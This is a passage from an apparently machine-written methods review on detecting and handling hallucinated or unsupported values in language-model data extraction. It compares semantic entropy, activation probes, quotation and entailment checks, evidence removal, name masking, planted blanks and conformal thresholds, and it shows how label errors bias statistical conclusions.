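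Later studies show that consistent errors are common enough to weaken semantic entropy as a signal. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reported an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA with five answers per question, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers that use the model's activations. *HACK* also found wrong answers with low semantic entropy, and found more after lowering the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. A low temperature weakens the signal further because it makes answers more repeatable without making them more accurate.

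*Semantic Energy* (2025) explains the blind spot by noting that entropy depends on how likely each answer is compared with the model's other possible answers. If one answer dominates, entropy is low even when the model has seen little about the subject. Unfamiliar subjects are therefore a risk, even though one would expect the most disagreement between answers there.

Repeated sampling also worked poorly when models wrote from supplied text. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on a sample from RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions in which people marked the passages that the source didn't support. Every method, including those that compare repeated answers, scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

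Semantic entropy also takes a lot of computation. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) estimate in *Grounding Probes* that it needs five to ten times as much as generating one answer. The semantic entropy probe, a later method, needs less because it trains a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single answer. The probe is usually somewhat less accurate than the original method, and because it predicts the same quantity, it probably misses much the same errors.

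### When the supplied text is misleading

A wrong or mismatched document can make a model more certain of a false answer. Zhou and colleagues took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, which both include supporting passages, and used GPT-4.1 mini to rewrite the passages with plausible errors. Three models then answered every question 15 times each with no passage, the correct passage and the misleading passage.

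The analysis focused on questions that a model usually answered correctly without a passage and usually answered wrongly with the misleading one. In all three models, the measured uncertainty fell or stayed low when the passage was added, even though it contradicted the model's usual answer. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B was given a passage saying that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US presidential election. When it was asked who was president, the first token of its answer had a raw score of 45.3, compared with 30.6 when it answered "Joe Biden" without a passage.

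The experiment calculated uncertainty from these raw scores, counting higher scores as more evidence. It also used only the most confident tokens in each response. The model might have been less certain about other tokens, so the experiment doesn't rule out every use of token uncertainty.

In data extraction, copying the false name is correct if the task is to report what the passage states. The danger is greater when the system retrieves the wrong document, such as another patient's record, because the model can copy a value from it with high confidence. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a passage is on the right subject but gives no answer, because the rewritten passages gave one.

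### Probes for names and numbers

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations. If h is the list of activations at one token, a linear probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are numbers learned from labeled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The probe needs no repeated answers, but it does need access to the activations and a set of examples with known errors. Nguyen and colleagues' policy for choosing when to decline was a related kind of classifier, which read the contributions of selected components.

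In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect individual false names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the training examples by searching the web for evidence about each one. Each probe then scored every token, and a name or date received the highest score among its tokens. Using the highest score handles cases like "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong.

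The table shows AUROCs for answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The probe with adapters also adds a small set of trained weights to the model, which improves detection but can slightly change the model's answers.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
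| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes had the largest advantage on long answers. On short ones, simpler signals can be just as good. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy scored 0.94 on trivia, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92. The same may hold for extracted values, which are also short, but these experiments again tested memory, not extraction.

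Even the better probe caught only about 70% of the false details in long answers when it wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. At these rates, it would flag 42 invented ages and 70 correct ones in the earlier example of 760 extracted ages, 60 of them invented. Withholding all 112 would usefully lower the share of invented ages from 7.9% to 2.8% (18 of 648), but most of the withheld ages would be correct. On SimpleQA, Obeso and colleagues found that reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

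The training labels also contain errors. A person agreed with 84% of Claude's labels in a sample of 50. In passages with deliberately inserted errors, Claude caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

More importantly for extraction, the probes' training labels record whether a detail is true. The probes can therefore help find invented values, but they aren't trained to flag true values that the model recalled.

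### HalluSAE

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, a study from April, built a probe from the output of sparse autoencoders, the networks that Ferrando and colleagues used to find signals for known and unknown names. In Gemma 2 9B, they re-expressed the activations at each layer as a combination of 131,072 possible features, of which about 30 are active at a time. They then built the detector in three steps:

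1. **Choose the layers.** For each answer, they measured the squared distance between its features and the average for correct answers. In the first 23 of the model's 42 layers, wrong and correct answers differed little. The gap then grew about twentyfold over the next 13 layers, so they used those.
2. **Choose the features.** They calculated how much each feature raised the score of the wrong token relative to the correct one, and kept the 100 features with the largest effects.
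3. **Train the probe.** A simple classifier learned to predict from those 100 features whether an answer was wrong.

In the second step, if feature i has activation s_i and direction w_i, and u_wrong and u_correct are the output weights of the two tokens, its contribution to the error is

C_i = s_i × w_i · (u_wrong − u_correct)

A positive value means the feature pushes the model toward the wrong token. Calculating the value requires the correct answers to the training examples, but the finished probe works without them.

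Chen and colleagues borrow terms from physics, calling the distance in the first step potential energy and its rapid growth a phase transition, but the method doesn't depend on the comparison. The choice of features matters more than the choice of layers. On data like the training set, the second step alone gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the first step alone.

Some of the features match recognizable errors. One was active when the model answered "1993" regardless of the correct year. Others were active when it shifted a number by a fixed amount or confused Newton with Einstein. The researchers chose these examples because the features were much more active on wrong answers, so most of the 100 are probably harder to interpret. A model that fills a field with the same year every time would have a semantic entropy of zero, but a probe might still detect the error, though the study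 didn't test this case separately.

### Performance on new data

A probe can learn patterns that hold only in its training examples. Chen and colleagues trained their probe on 1,440 examples from HaluEval, a standard collection of correct and false answers, and tested it on other HaluEval examples and on 4,000 answers to trivia questions. The table gives the AUROC for each test. SAPLMA and HaloScope are earlier detectors that also use activations.

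| Method | HaluEval | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| HaloScope | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| SAPLMA | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.72 |

HalluSAE scored highest on both sets, but on new data the chance that it ranked a wrong answer as less suspect than a correct one rose from 7% to 20%. Its lead over semantic entropy, which needs no training examples, shrank from 30 points to 9, and it was barely better than HaloScope.

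The trivia result is a better guide to how well the probe works than the HaluEval score, which may be too high. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that differences in wording alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. In the setup they examined, the prompt contained both the correct answer and the false one, so a detector could succeed without measuring the model's uncertainty. It is unclear whether the HalluSAE experiment had the same flaw, because none of the methods it compared classified answers by wording alone.

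Other probes have kept their accuracy on new data. The probes by Obeso and colleagues did as well on long medical answers as on answers like those in their training data, and they also worked on mathematics. They were trained on about 25,000 answers on a wide range of subjects, compared with 1,440 examples for HalluSAE. Long answers were also better training material. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones, while those trained only on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short ones.

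*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) provides further evidence that probes benefit from varied training data. In tests on Llama 3.3 70B, probes scored above 0.95 on the type of statement they were trained on. They also worked well on some other types, but one probe trained on a particular kind of lie scored 0.28 on other statements, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on all the types did well on all of them. These tests concerned lying and flattery, so the exact scores don't apply to missing data.

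None of these tests measures detection on subjects the model barely knows. Trivia and medicine can be new to a probe but familiar to the model. A better test would group people, organizations or papers by how rarely they appear in training text and report a score for each group. Until such results exist, someone using a probe on obscure subjects would need to label some of their own values and measure how well the probe works.

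### Probes that read the document as well

Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probes to detect unsupported claims rather than false ones. A separate open model, which they call an observer, reads the context, the question and the finished answer. The probe averages the observer's activations at a middle layer over the answer's tokens, reduces them to 512 numbers and estimates the chance that the source doesn't support part of the answer. The training labels come from RAGTruth, where people compared each answer with its source, so a true detail that the source lacks should count as an error.

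The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 labeled responses and tested it on 2,700 others, from six models. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 across four observers. When the researchers asked the same observers directly whether any part of the response lacked support, the AUROC was only 0.418 to 0.728. The activations therefore contained information that the observers' direct answers did not reflect.

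Adding a second detector, which marks unsupported passages, raised the score to 0.924. The probe also worked on responses from models that were not in its training data, with a drop of about 0.02. But it did worse at a fixed cutoff when errors were rare. For two models with error rates of about 10%, the F1 score was about 0.40, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 across all six models.

These results conflict with those of Hussain and Kantarcioglu, who found that no method worked on RAGTruth. The amount of training data is a likely reason. They trained their probes on about 400 of their 500 responses, and one of these probes used more than 49,000 numbers per response. Rathmayr and colleagues found that even with 15,090 examples, a probe could memorize its training data unless they limited its complexity. The studies also used different layers and stored the models at different numerical precision,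 and no experiment has separated these effects.

Mixing tasks probably inflates the higher scores somewhat, because a probe can score higher by recognizing which kinds of task produce more errors. Within single tasks, the AUROC was 0.86 to 0.88 for descriptions of data, 0.86 to 0.87 for answers to questions and 0.77 to 0.84 for summaries. These are still far above chance, so the probe must also detect differences between responses to the same kind of task.

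### Signals available through an API

Many researchers use commercial models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers but gives no access to the weights. This limits which signals they can use.

| Signal | What it requires | Available through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | An extra field or question | Yes |
| Agreement between answers | Several answers to each question | Yes |
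| Semantic entropy from counts | Several answers and a model to group them | Yes |
| Token probability, P(True) | Probabilities of output tokens | Only if the provider returns them |
| Probe on the answering model | Its activations | No |
| Probe on an observer | The context and answer, plus an open model | Yes |

Access to token probabilities can change. GPT-4 didn't provide them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but it did by the time they published. A provider may also return probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, which is enough to estimate token entropy but not to calculate it exactly.

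Repeated sampling is often affordable for extraction because the outputs are short. Van Weesep and colleagues paid $3 to $9 to label 1,000 bioassay records with commercial models. At the same prices, ten answers per record would cost roughly $30 to $90. An observer has to read each answer only once, which took 0.06 to 0.2 seconds on a data-center graphics processor.

The observer is the only option in the table that directly estimates whether the document supports the answer. However, the published probes were trained on prose and give one score to a whole response. One bad value could give a 38-field record a high score, and the score wouldn't show which field was wrong. Using this method on extracted records would mean scoring each field separately, and first testing the probe on values that someone has checked against the documents.

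## Tests against the evidence, and where to set the threshold

A model can assign high confidence to a value that the document doesn't contain, so it helps to check directly whether the document supports the value. A researcher can require a supporting quotation, remove the evidence, hide names, or add fields that should stay blank. These tests are sometimes wrong too, so the researcher also needs a rule for which values to keep.

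### Requiring a quotation

The simplest test is to have the model return a supporting quotation with every value, then search the document for that quotation. If the model invents both a mean age and a sentence containing it, the search fails and the software deletes the value. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, applied this test to descriptions of about 410,000 plants, aquatic species and pets. Of 10.8 million cells, the model left 37.5% blank and the search rejected 9.5%, which is about 15% of the cells where the model gave a value. The document may have supported some of the rejected values, since a model can miscopy a real passage.

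An audit found an exact match for the quotation in only 90.1% of the saved records that had one, although the search should already have removed the rest. Another 62,000 records had no quotation. Software has to reject these explicitly, because a simple text search finds an empty quotation in every document. Another language model wrote the species descriptions, so even an exact match doesn't show that a value is true of the species.

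Approximate matching tolerates small copying errors, but the result depends on the cut-off. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) flagged 7.7% of quotations when a match required 80% similarity and 6.1% when it required 70%. Either cut-off can let a wrong number through. A 50-character quotation that has 48.2 where the report has 43.2 is still 98% similar to the original. Numbers should therefore match exactly, as *VERITYGATE* (2026) requires for dollar amounts, percentages and counts.

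Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, measured how well an existence check works on legal citations that DeepSeek V3 extracted from Italian tax judgments. Their software looked for the citation's text, then for a matching standard identifier, and finally for its number and year within 100 characters of each other. Experts found 31 bad citations among 264. The software removed 29 of them along with 7 valid ones, which lowered the error rate from 11.7% to 0.9%. Twelve of the 31 were phrases that appeared in the judgment but that the model had mislabeled as legal principles. The other 19 were absent from the judgment, and the software caught 17 of them. The two it missed named the wrong court, but their number and year appeared in the judgment.

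A real quotation may still not support the value. The experts considered only about 73% of the remaining citations relevant to the legal issue, though most of the others did appear in the judgment. In a column of mean ages, the equivalent error is an age that belongs to the control group or to another study cited in the report. A recalled value can also pass the check if the model attaches a real passage on the same subject. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a system that answers questions only with passages copied from research papers. This prevents invented wording, but someone still has to judge whether the passage answers the question.

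### Checking whether the passage supports the value

A passage entails a value if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the value. A second model can judge this. LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 claims with source documents and human labels, measures how well models do so. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) used it to test two commercial models and their own product, which combines three models and rejects a claim only if two agree. The last column below applies each checker's rates to the running example of 760 extracted ages, 60 of them invented.

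| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Invented ages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 89.1% | 66.6% | 20 of 644 (3.1%) |
| Model B | 88.4% | 66.3% | 20 of 639 (3.1%) |
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 14 of 587 (2.4%) |

GauntletScore catches more invented ages but removes 127 real ones, compared with 76 for Model A. The average of its two rates is 79.5%, about the same as the best single model on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026. This average varies with the material, and is 90.6% on one of the benchmark's 11 datasets but 60.0% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

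All three checkers did badly on news summaries that were mostly right. Of the 57 unsupported summaries, Model A caught 21 and GauntletScore caught 33. GauntletScore caught more partly because it checked each sentence separately. An extracted record with one invented field is also mostly right, which is another reason to check each field separately. The averages may also overstate how well the checkers would do on extracted values. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) found that six models judged claims that directly answer a question less accurately than side details, and an extracted value is a direct answer.

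A checker is also a language model, so it may approve a value recalled from training because it learned the same fact. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) addresses this risk by removing evidence from the checker's input. The same test works on the model that extracts the values.

### Removing the evidence

If a model gives the same value with and without the document, it may not have used the document. In *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues applied this comparison to questions about images. They counted an answer as a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as genuine if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer. If the two answers differed, they called the case ambiguous, because the model could have used the image or made a different guess.

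They then trained probes to predict these labels from the activations of two open models, with equal numbers of mirages and genuine answers in the test set. Probes using only the activations with the image were right 72% of the time for Ovis2.5 2B and 61% for Qwen3 32B. Probes using the difference between the activations with and without the image were right 92% and 77% of the time. That comparison favors the second kind of probe, because the labels depend on the answer without the image.

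Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. In some cases the model guesses from the wording of the question, and in others it behaves internally as if it had seen an image. The evidence is that probes worked best on radiology questions, where the wording contains few clues to the answer. This is a correlation, and the labels are approximate, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

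For data extraction, no probe is necessary, because software can compare the values the model gives with and without the document. This comparison catches recalled values and habitual guesses, such as "SPSS" for any article that names no software, but it misses guesses based on the document. For example, if a report mentions that the participants were undergraduates, the model might invent a mean age of 20, then leave the cell blank when the report is removed. A more precise test deletes only the passage that the model quoted. If the model still returns the same age, that passage wasn't its only basis.

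The test also flags some supported values. A report on a famous trial may state a mean age that the model also learned in training, so an unchanged value is only a reason to check the document. The prompt should also not mention the removal, since Asadi and colleagues found that models answer differently when told that an image is missing.

### Masking names

Replacing names with placeholders stopped GPT-5.6 Luna from filling in celebrities' details in Wang and Song's experiment. It can also serve as a narrower test for recall. If a value disappears when the name is replaced, the model probably supplied it from memory. This test doesn't catch a guess that would suit anyone, such as a typical age for a study's participants, because that guess doesn't depend on the name.

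The masking has to be thorough. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models recovered a hidden name more often when the other names in the passage remained visible. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes a stricter procedure for texts about companies. A model replaces the identifying details, and a re-identification test then checks whether the company is still recognizable. If it is, a model paraphrases the text and the test runs again, for up to three rounds of increasingly aggressive masking. This procedure also replaces all dates and numbers, so it would remove many of the values a researcher wants to extract.

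Masking can also make correct answers harder to find. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that more capable models may lose more accuracy because they rely more on names. That is another reason to mask only a sample, as a test.

Developers can also mask text during training. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a model trained on text with anonymized names scored 2.9 on questions it had to answer from memory, compared with 34.1 for a standard model. Its score on a test of factual question answering rose from 43.1 to 48.1. Masking random tokens at the same rate lowered the memory score only to 28.7, so the effect depends on hiding names. Such a model would recall few values, but these scores don't measure how often it would invent one.

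### Planting known blanks

A researcher can also create blanks, for example by deleting the mean age from reports that state it. Any age the model then returns is unsupported. This test measures how often the model fills a blank, which the researcher can use to estimate how many bad values the real column contains, though not which ones they are.

Let N be the number of reports, F the number of filled cells and g the share of planted blanks that the model fills. If the model returns every age that a report states, the number of reports that state one is

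s = (F − gN) / (1 − g)

Suppose the model fills 40 of 200 planted blanks, so g is 20%. If 760 cells are filled in 1,000 reports, s is (760 − 0.2 × 1,000) / 0.8 = 700, which leaves 60 unsupported ages. With only 200 planted blanks, the true g could plausibly be from 15% to 26%, so the estimate of unsupported ages ranges from about 42 to 84.

The planted blanks must resemble natural ones. A field for shoe size would be too easy, because models are unlikely to invent a value that clinical reports don't normally contain. If a researcher deletes the sentence that gives an age, the age may still appear in a table or the abstract, and the model would then be right to return it. Researchers can also use planted blanks to test the other methods, by counting how many of the known bad values a quotation search or a support checker catches.

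### Keeping, withholding or reviewing a value

Most of these tests produce a score or can contribute to one, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Suppose a filter catches 80% of the 60 invented ages and wrongly removes 10% of the 700 real ones. It removes 48 invented ages and 70 real ones, leaving 642 values, of which 12 (1.9%) are invented. Coverage falls from 76% to 64%.

Of the 118 removed ages, 70 are real. If a person looks up all 118 instead of deleting them, the column regains those 70 and ends up with 712 ages, 12 of them invented. Review is even more valuable when errors are rare. With 700 real ages and 10 invented ones, the same filter would remove 70 real ages to catch 8 invented ones.

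The choice between keeping, withholding and reviewing can follow from costs. Under the earlier scoring rule, a blank is worth 0 and keeping a value is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, where L is the cost of an error and p is a calibrated estimate of the chance that the value is correct. If a review that always settles the question costs r, reviewing the value is worth p − r. It therefore makes sense to

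- withhold the value if p is below r,
- keep it if p is above 1 − r/L,
- review it if p is in between.

If an error costs 9 and a review costs 0.2, it is best to withhold values with less than a 20% chance of being correct, keep those above about 98% and review the rest. A single threshold makes sense only when nobody has time to review.

In GauntletScore, the two cheaper models both judged a claim supported with high confidence in 20% of cases, and they were right in 98.7% of those cases. A researcher could use this strict rule to accept values automatically and spend more effort reviewing the others.

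### Learning which answers to keep

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared two ways to improve a model's decision to answer or abstain. One was to train Qwen3 14B to abstain, using rewards that penalized errors. The other was to leave the model unchanged and train a separate selector to judge its answers, using 8,000 answers to 2,000 trivia questions. The baseline was the model's own P(True) score, adjusted with labeled data to match the actual share of correct answers.

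On new questions from the same collection, TriviaQA, the selector raised the share of answers kept from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among them from 23.0% to 14.5%. These figures combine results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and at 0.85 the baseline kept only 2 of 2,000 answers. The reward training gave inconsistent results across three runs, so the study doesn't establish whether it helps.

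Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, posted in April, combined an instruction to abstain with a filter on the finished answer. The filter calculates

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

where A is the agreement among three answers, P is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the context. It withholds any answer with S above 0.55.

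The table shows how often three older OpenAI models answered when they should have abstained, as a share of all 50 test questions.

| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The combination was no better than the instruction alone for the two stronger models. It also made them too cautious, as the instruction had, and each declined one of the ten answerable questions. If that 10% rate held for the 700 reports that state a mean age, each model would miss 70 real ages, but ten questions are too few for a reliable estimate.

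The filter was more useful for the weakest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. On 100 questions without any context, the instruction led it to abstain only 62 times, while the filter withheld every answer. But when two sources contradicted each other, the filter alone missed 70% of the unsupported answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The models had consistently given one source's answer, and the words of their answers appeared in the context, so all three parts of the score looked good.

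### Recall at 90% precision

In *Auto-Fill*, a July 2026 study of missing table cells, Liu, He and colleagues set a target that at least 90% of the values kept be exactly right. They trained three small models, one to use general knowledge, one to reason in text and one to write a formula. In a table of election results, for example, a formula can calculate one candidate's share as 100% minus the other candidates' shares. To measure confidence in a formula, the software applies it to the rest of the column and counts how many known values it reproduces. The researchers calibrated the three models' confidence scores on 2,000 labeled cells so that the system could choose the most confident answer or abstain.

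Recall at 90% precision is the share of all missing cells that the system fills correctly while keeping 90% of the values it fills correct. For versions built on Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, it was 50% and 53% on tables from familiar sources, and 73% and 76% on tables from new ones. Recall was higher on the new tables because, in three of the six new collections, a formula or a repeated entry gives the answer. On the other three, recall averaged 51% and 57%, close to the results for familiar sources.

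This is good evidence that the system's ranking of its answers holds up on new tables. It doesn't show whether a threshold would also hold up, because the researchers used the correct answers to find the point of 90% precision separately for each test set. A person with a new table doesn't have those answers and must use a threshold chosen on other data. Every test cell also had a true value, so the experiment didn't measure how the system treats cells that should stay blank.

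### Cut-offs with a guarantee

Conformal methods use labeled data to choose a cut-off that keeps errors below a target. In the basic version, which *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes, the method returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a single extracted value, a related procedure has three steps:

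1. **Label.** Check n random reports by hand and record the model's confidence and whether its value is correct.
2. **Set a target.** Choose α, the highest acceptable chance that a report contributes a wrong value to the table.
3. **Choose the cut-off.** Lower the confidence required to keep a value as far as possible while (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of wrong values kept among the labeled reports.

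The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next report as an error in advance. With 400 labeled reports and a target of 2%, the cut-off can let through 7 wrong values, because 8/401 is just under 2%. If the new reports resemble the labeled ones, the average chance that a new report contributes a wrong value is at most 2%. This guarantee does not depend on how the model works or whether its confidence is calibrated.

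The target applies to all reports, including those whose cells are left blank. It allows an average of 20 wrong values in 1,000 reports, which is 3.1% of the column if the column has 642 values. Terven and colleagues point out this difference, and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* therefore aims to control the error rate among the answers that are kept. A simple way to check that rate is to fix a cut-off and then inspect a random sample of the values it keeps. If a sample of 200 contains no errors, the error rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. Trying several cut-offs on the same sample and reporting the best one would invalidate this figure.

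### Why unfamiliar data break the guarantee

Conformal guarantees require the labeled and new items to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them wouldn't change the probabilities. A random sample from one collection of reports meets this condition for the rest of that collection. Labeled data from well-known trials doesn't meet it for obscure trials, because the same confidence score may mean 97% accuracy on well-known trials and 70% on obscure ones.

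A threshold can transfer badly to a new dataset, as it did for Terven and colleagues' selector, although theirs came from ordinary calibration without a conformal guarantee. They calibrated the selector on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. At a threshold of 0.65, each answer kept should have at least a 65% chance of being right, so no more than 35% of them should be wrong.

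| Threshold | Highest acceptable error rate | TriviaQA: coverage | Error rate | NQ-Open: coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 35% | 41% | 16% | 15% | 46% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 21% | 11% | 4% | 34% |

On NQ-Open, the selector scored worse than if it had abstained from every question, given the penalties for errors. It still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but the threshold did not mean the same thing as on TriviaQA. Automatic grading made the result look worse than it was by marking some correct answers as wrong. After a partial manual review, the selector still scored slightly below always abstaining.

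The fall in coverage from 41% to 15% was a warning sign that could be detected without labels. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a conformal method was calibrated on one dataset and tested on another. In all 12 combinations, 96% to 100% of the answer sets were empty. Empty sets should be rare when the data are similar. But stable coverage doesn't prove that a cut-off still works. A model can become more confident on new data without becoming more accurate, as Zhou and colleagues found with misleading passages.

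*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) notes that a change of prompt can have the same effect as a change of subject, so a researcher who rewords the extraction instructions should check the cut-off again. The remedy is to label some of the new data. If a collection mixes familiar and obscure subjects, each group needs its own labels, because a cut-off that meets the target on average can still let through too many errors among the obscure ones. At a target of 2%, the conformal formula requires at least 49 labeled reports per group, even if none has a wrong value. Planted blanks can't simply count toward that number, because the labeled sample must contain natural blanks in their usual proportion, and the researcher decides how many to plant.

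## What unsupported values do to an analysis, and how to correct for them

Some unsupported values will remain in a dataset even after careful filtering. Their effect on a result depends on how many there are, which rows they fall in and how they differ from the correct values. A researcher can estimate that effect by checking a random sample by hand, and then subtract it from the result.

### Three kinds of bias

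Invented values are often typical, which makes a dataset look less varied than it is. Suppose 700 of 1,000 study reports state a mean age, these ages average 50 with a standard deviation of 12, and a model enters 50 in the other 300 cells. The average stays the same, but the standard deviation falls to 10. The standard error of the average, which measures its likely distance from the truth, falls from 0.45 to 0.32 years. The confidence interval is therefore 30% narrower, although the 300 filled cells add no information. If age is the outcome in a regression, the slopes also shrink by about 30%, because the filled rows show no relationship between age and anything else.

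Errors that occur at random weaken associations. Let p be the true share of documents with some label, m the share of those that the model misses, and f the share of the remaining documents that it falsely marks. The share in the dataset is then

observed share = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − f − m)p

If the false positive rate f and the false negative rate m are the same in two groups, the measured difference between the groups is the true difference multiplied by 1 − f − m. When both rates are 10%, true shares of 30% and 20% are measured as 34% and 26%. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), standard methods can correct small errors of roughly this kind. Large errors that are related to other variables are worse, because collecting more data doesn't correct the estimate.

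Error rates that differ between groups can create an association where there is none. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether companies fund obscure clinical trials more often than well-known ones, and has a model mark every report that states industry funding. The true share is 20% in both groups. The model finds all of these reports, but it also wrongly marks 2% of the remaining reports on well-known trials and 12% of the remaining reports on obscure ones.

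| | Well-known trials | Obscure trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| State industry funding | 200 | 200 |
| Falsely marked | 2% of 800 = 16 | 12% of 800 = 96 |
| Marked in the dataset | 216 (21.6%) | 296 (29.6%) |

The dataset shows a gap of 8 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.216 × 0.784/1,000 + 0.296 × 0.704/1,000) = 0.0194

The gap is about four standard errors wide. If the labels were correct and the groups really had the same rate, a gap this large would occur less than once in 20,000 samples, so it would easily pass a standard significance test. The labels are also 94.4% accurate, with only 112 of 2,000 wrong. Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because with 10,000 reports per group the same error rates would produce a gap 13 standard errors wide.

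Familiarity can also shift a result in the opposite direction, as when GPT-5.6 Luna filled in occupations for people with famous names and left them blank for others. Filtering before analysis doesn't necessarily help, because a filter may remove more values from one group than the other.

High label accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee valid confidence intervals. In a simulation from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

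### Wrong conclusions from 13 million labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions in realistic research. The title refers to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The choice of model and prompt can lead even a careful researcher to a wrong conclusion by accident.

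The researchers took 37 labeling tasks from 21 social science datasets, with texts that included tweets, news articles, party manifestos and survey answers. Eighteen models labeled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One compared Conservative and Labour manifestos to see which contained more right-wing economic positions. About half of the comparisons grouped texts by information that came with the dataset, such as the author's gender, and the others grouped them by keyword, by length or at random.

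For each hypothesis, they ran one logistic regression on human labels and others on the labels from each model and prompt, 1.4 million regressions in all. They treated the result from human labels as correct and counted three kinds of error at the usual 5% significance level:

- **False positive.** Only the model's labels show a significant difference.
- **Missed effect.** Only the human labels show one.
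- **Reversed effect.** Both show one, but in opposite directions.

The overall risk is half the sum of the three rates, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels.

| Source of labels | Overall risk | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
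| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

Larger models missed and reversed fewer effects, but the smallest and largest Llama models had about the same false positive rate. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave the right direction for an effect, its estimated size was off by 41% on average. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humor to above 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology, factual accuracy or the framing of an issue.

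### Why accurate labels still gave wrong answers

On one essay-labeling task, some labels had an F1 score of 93% but led to wrong conclusions half the time. Baumann and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict the errors, but it explained only 15% of the variation, and label quality accounted for 7.7% of that part. Whether prompts were short or detailed, and whether they included examples, accounted for almost none. The risk was also unrelated to how well human coders agreed, so a task that people find easy isn't necessarily safe to give a model.

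One reason is that the models' errors weren't random. Random labels produced false positives for only 8% of hypotheses, because they had no relationship to the groups being compared. GPT-4o's labels were far more accurate but produced more than three times as many false positives. On several tasks, the models' labels also led to more wrong conclusions than correct labels with the same amount of random error added. The clinical trials example shows the same pattern, with errors concentrated in one group.

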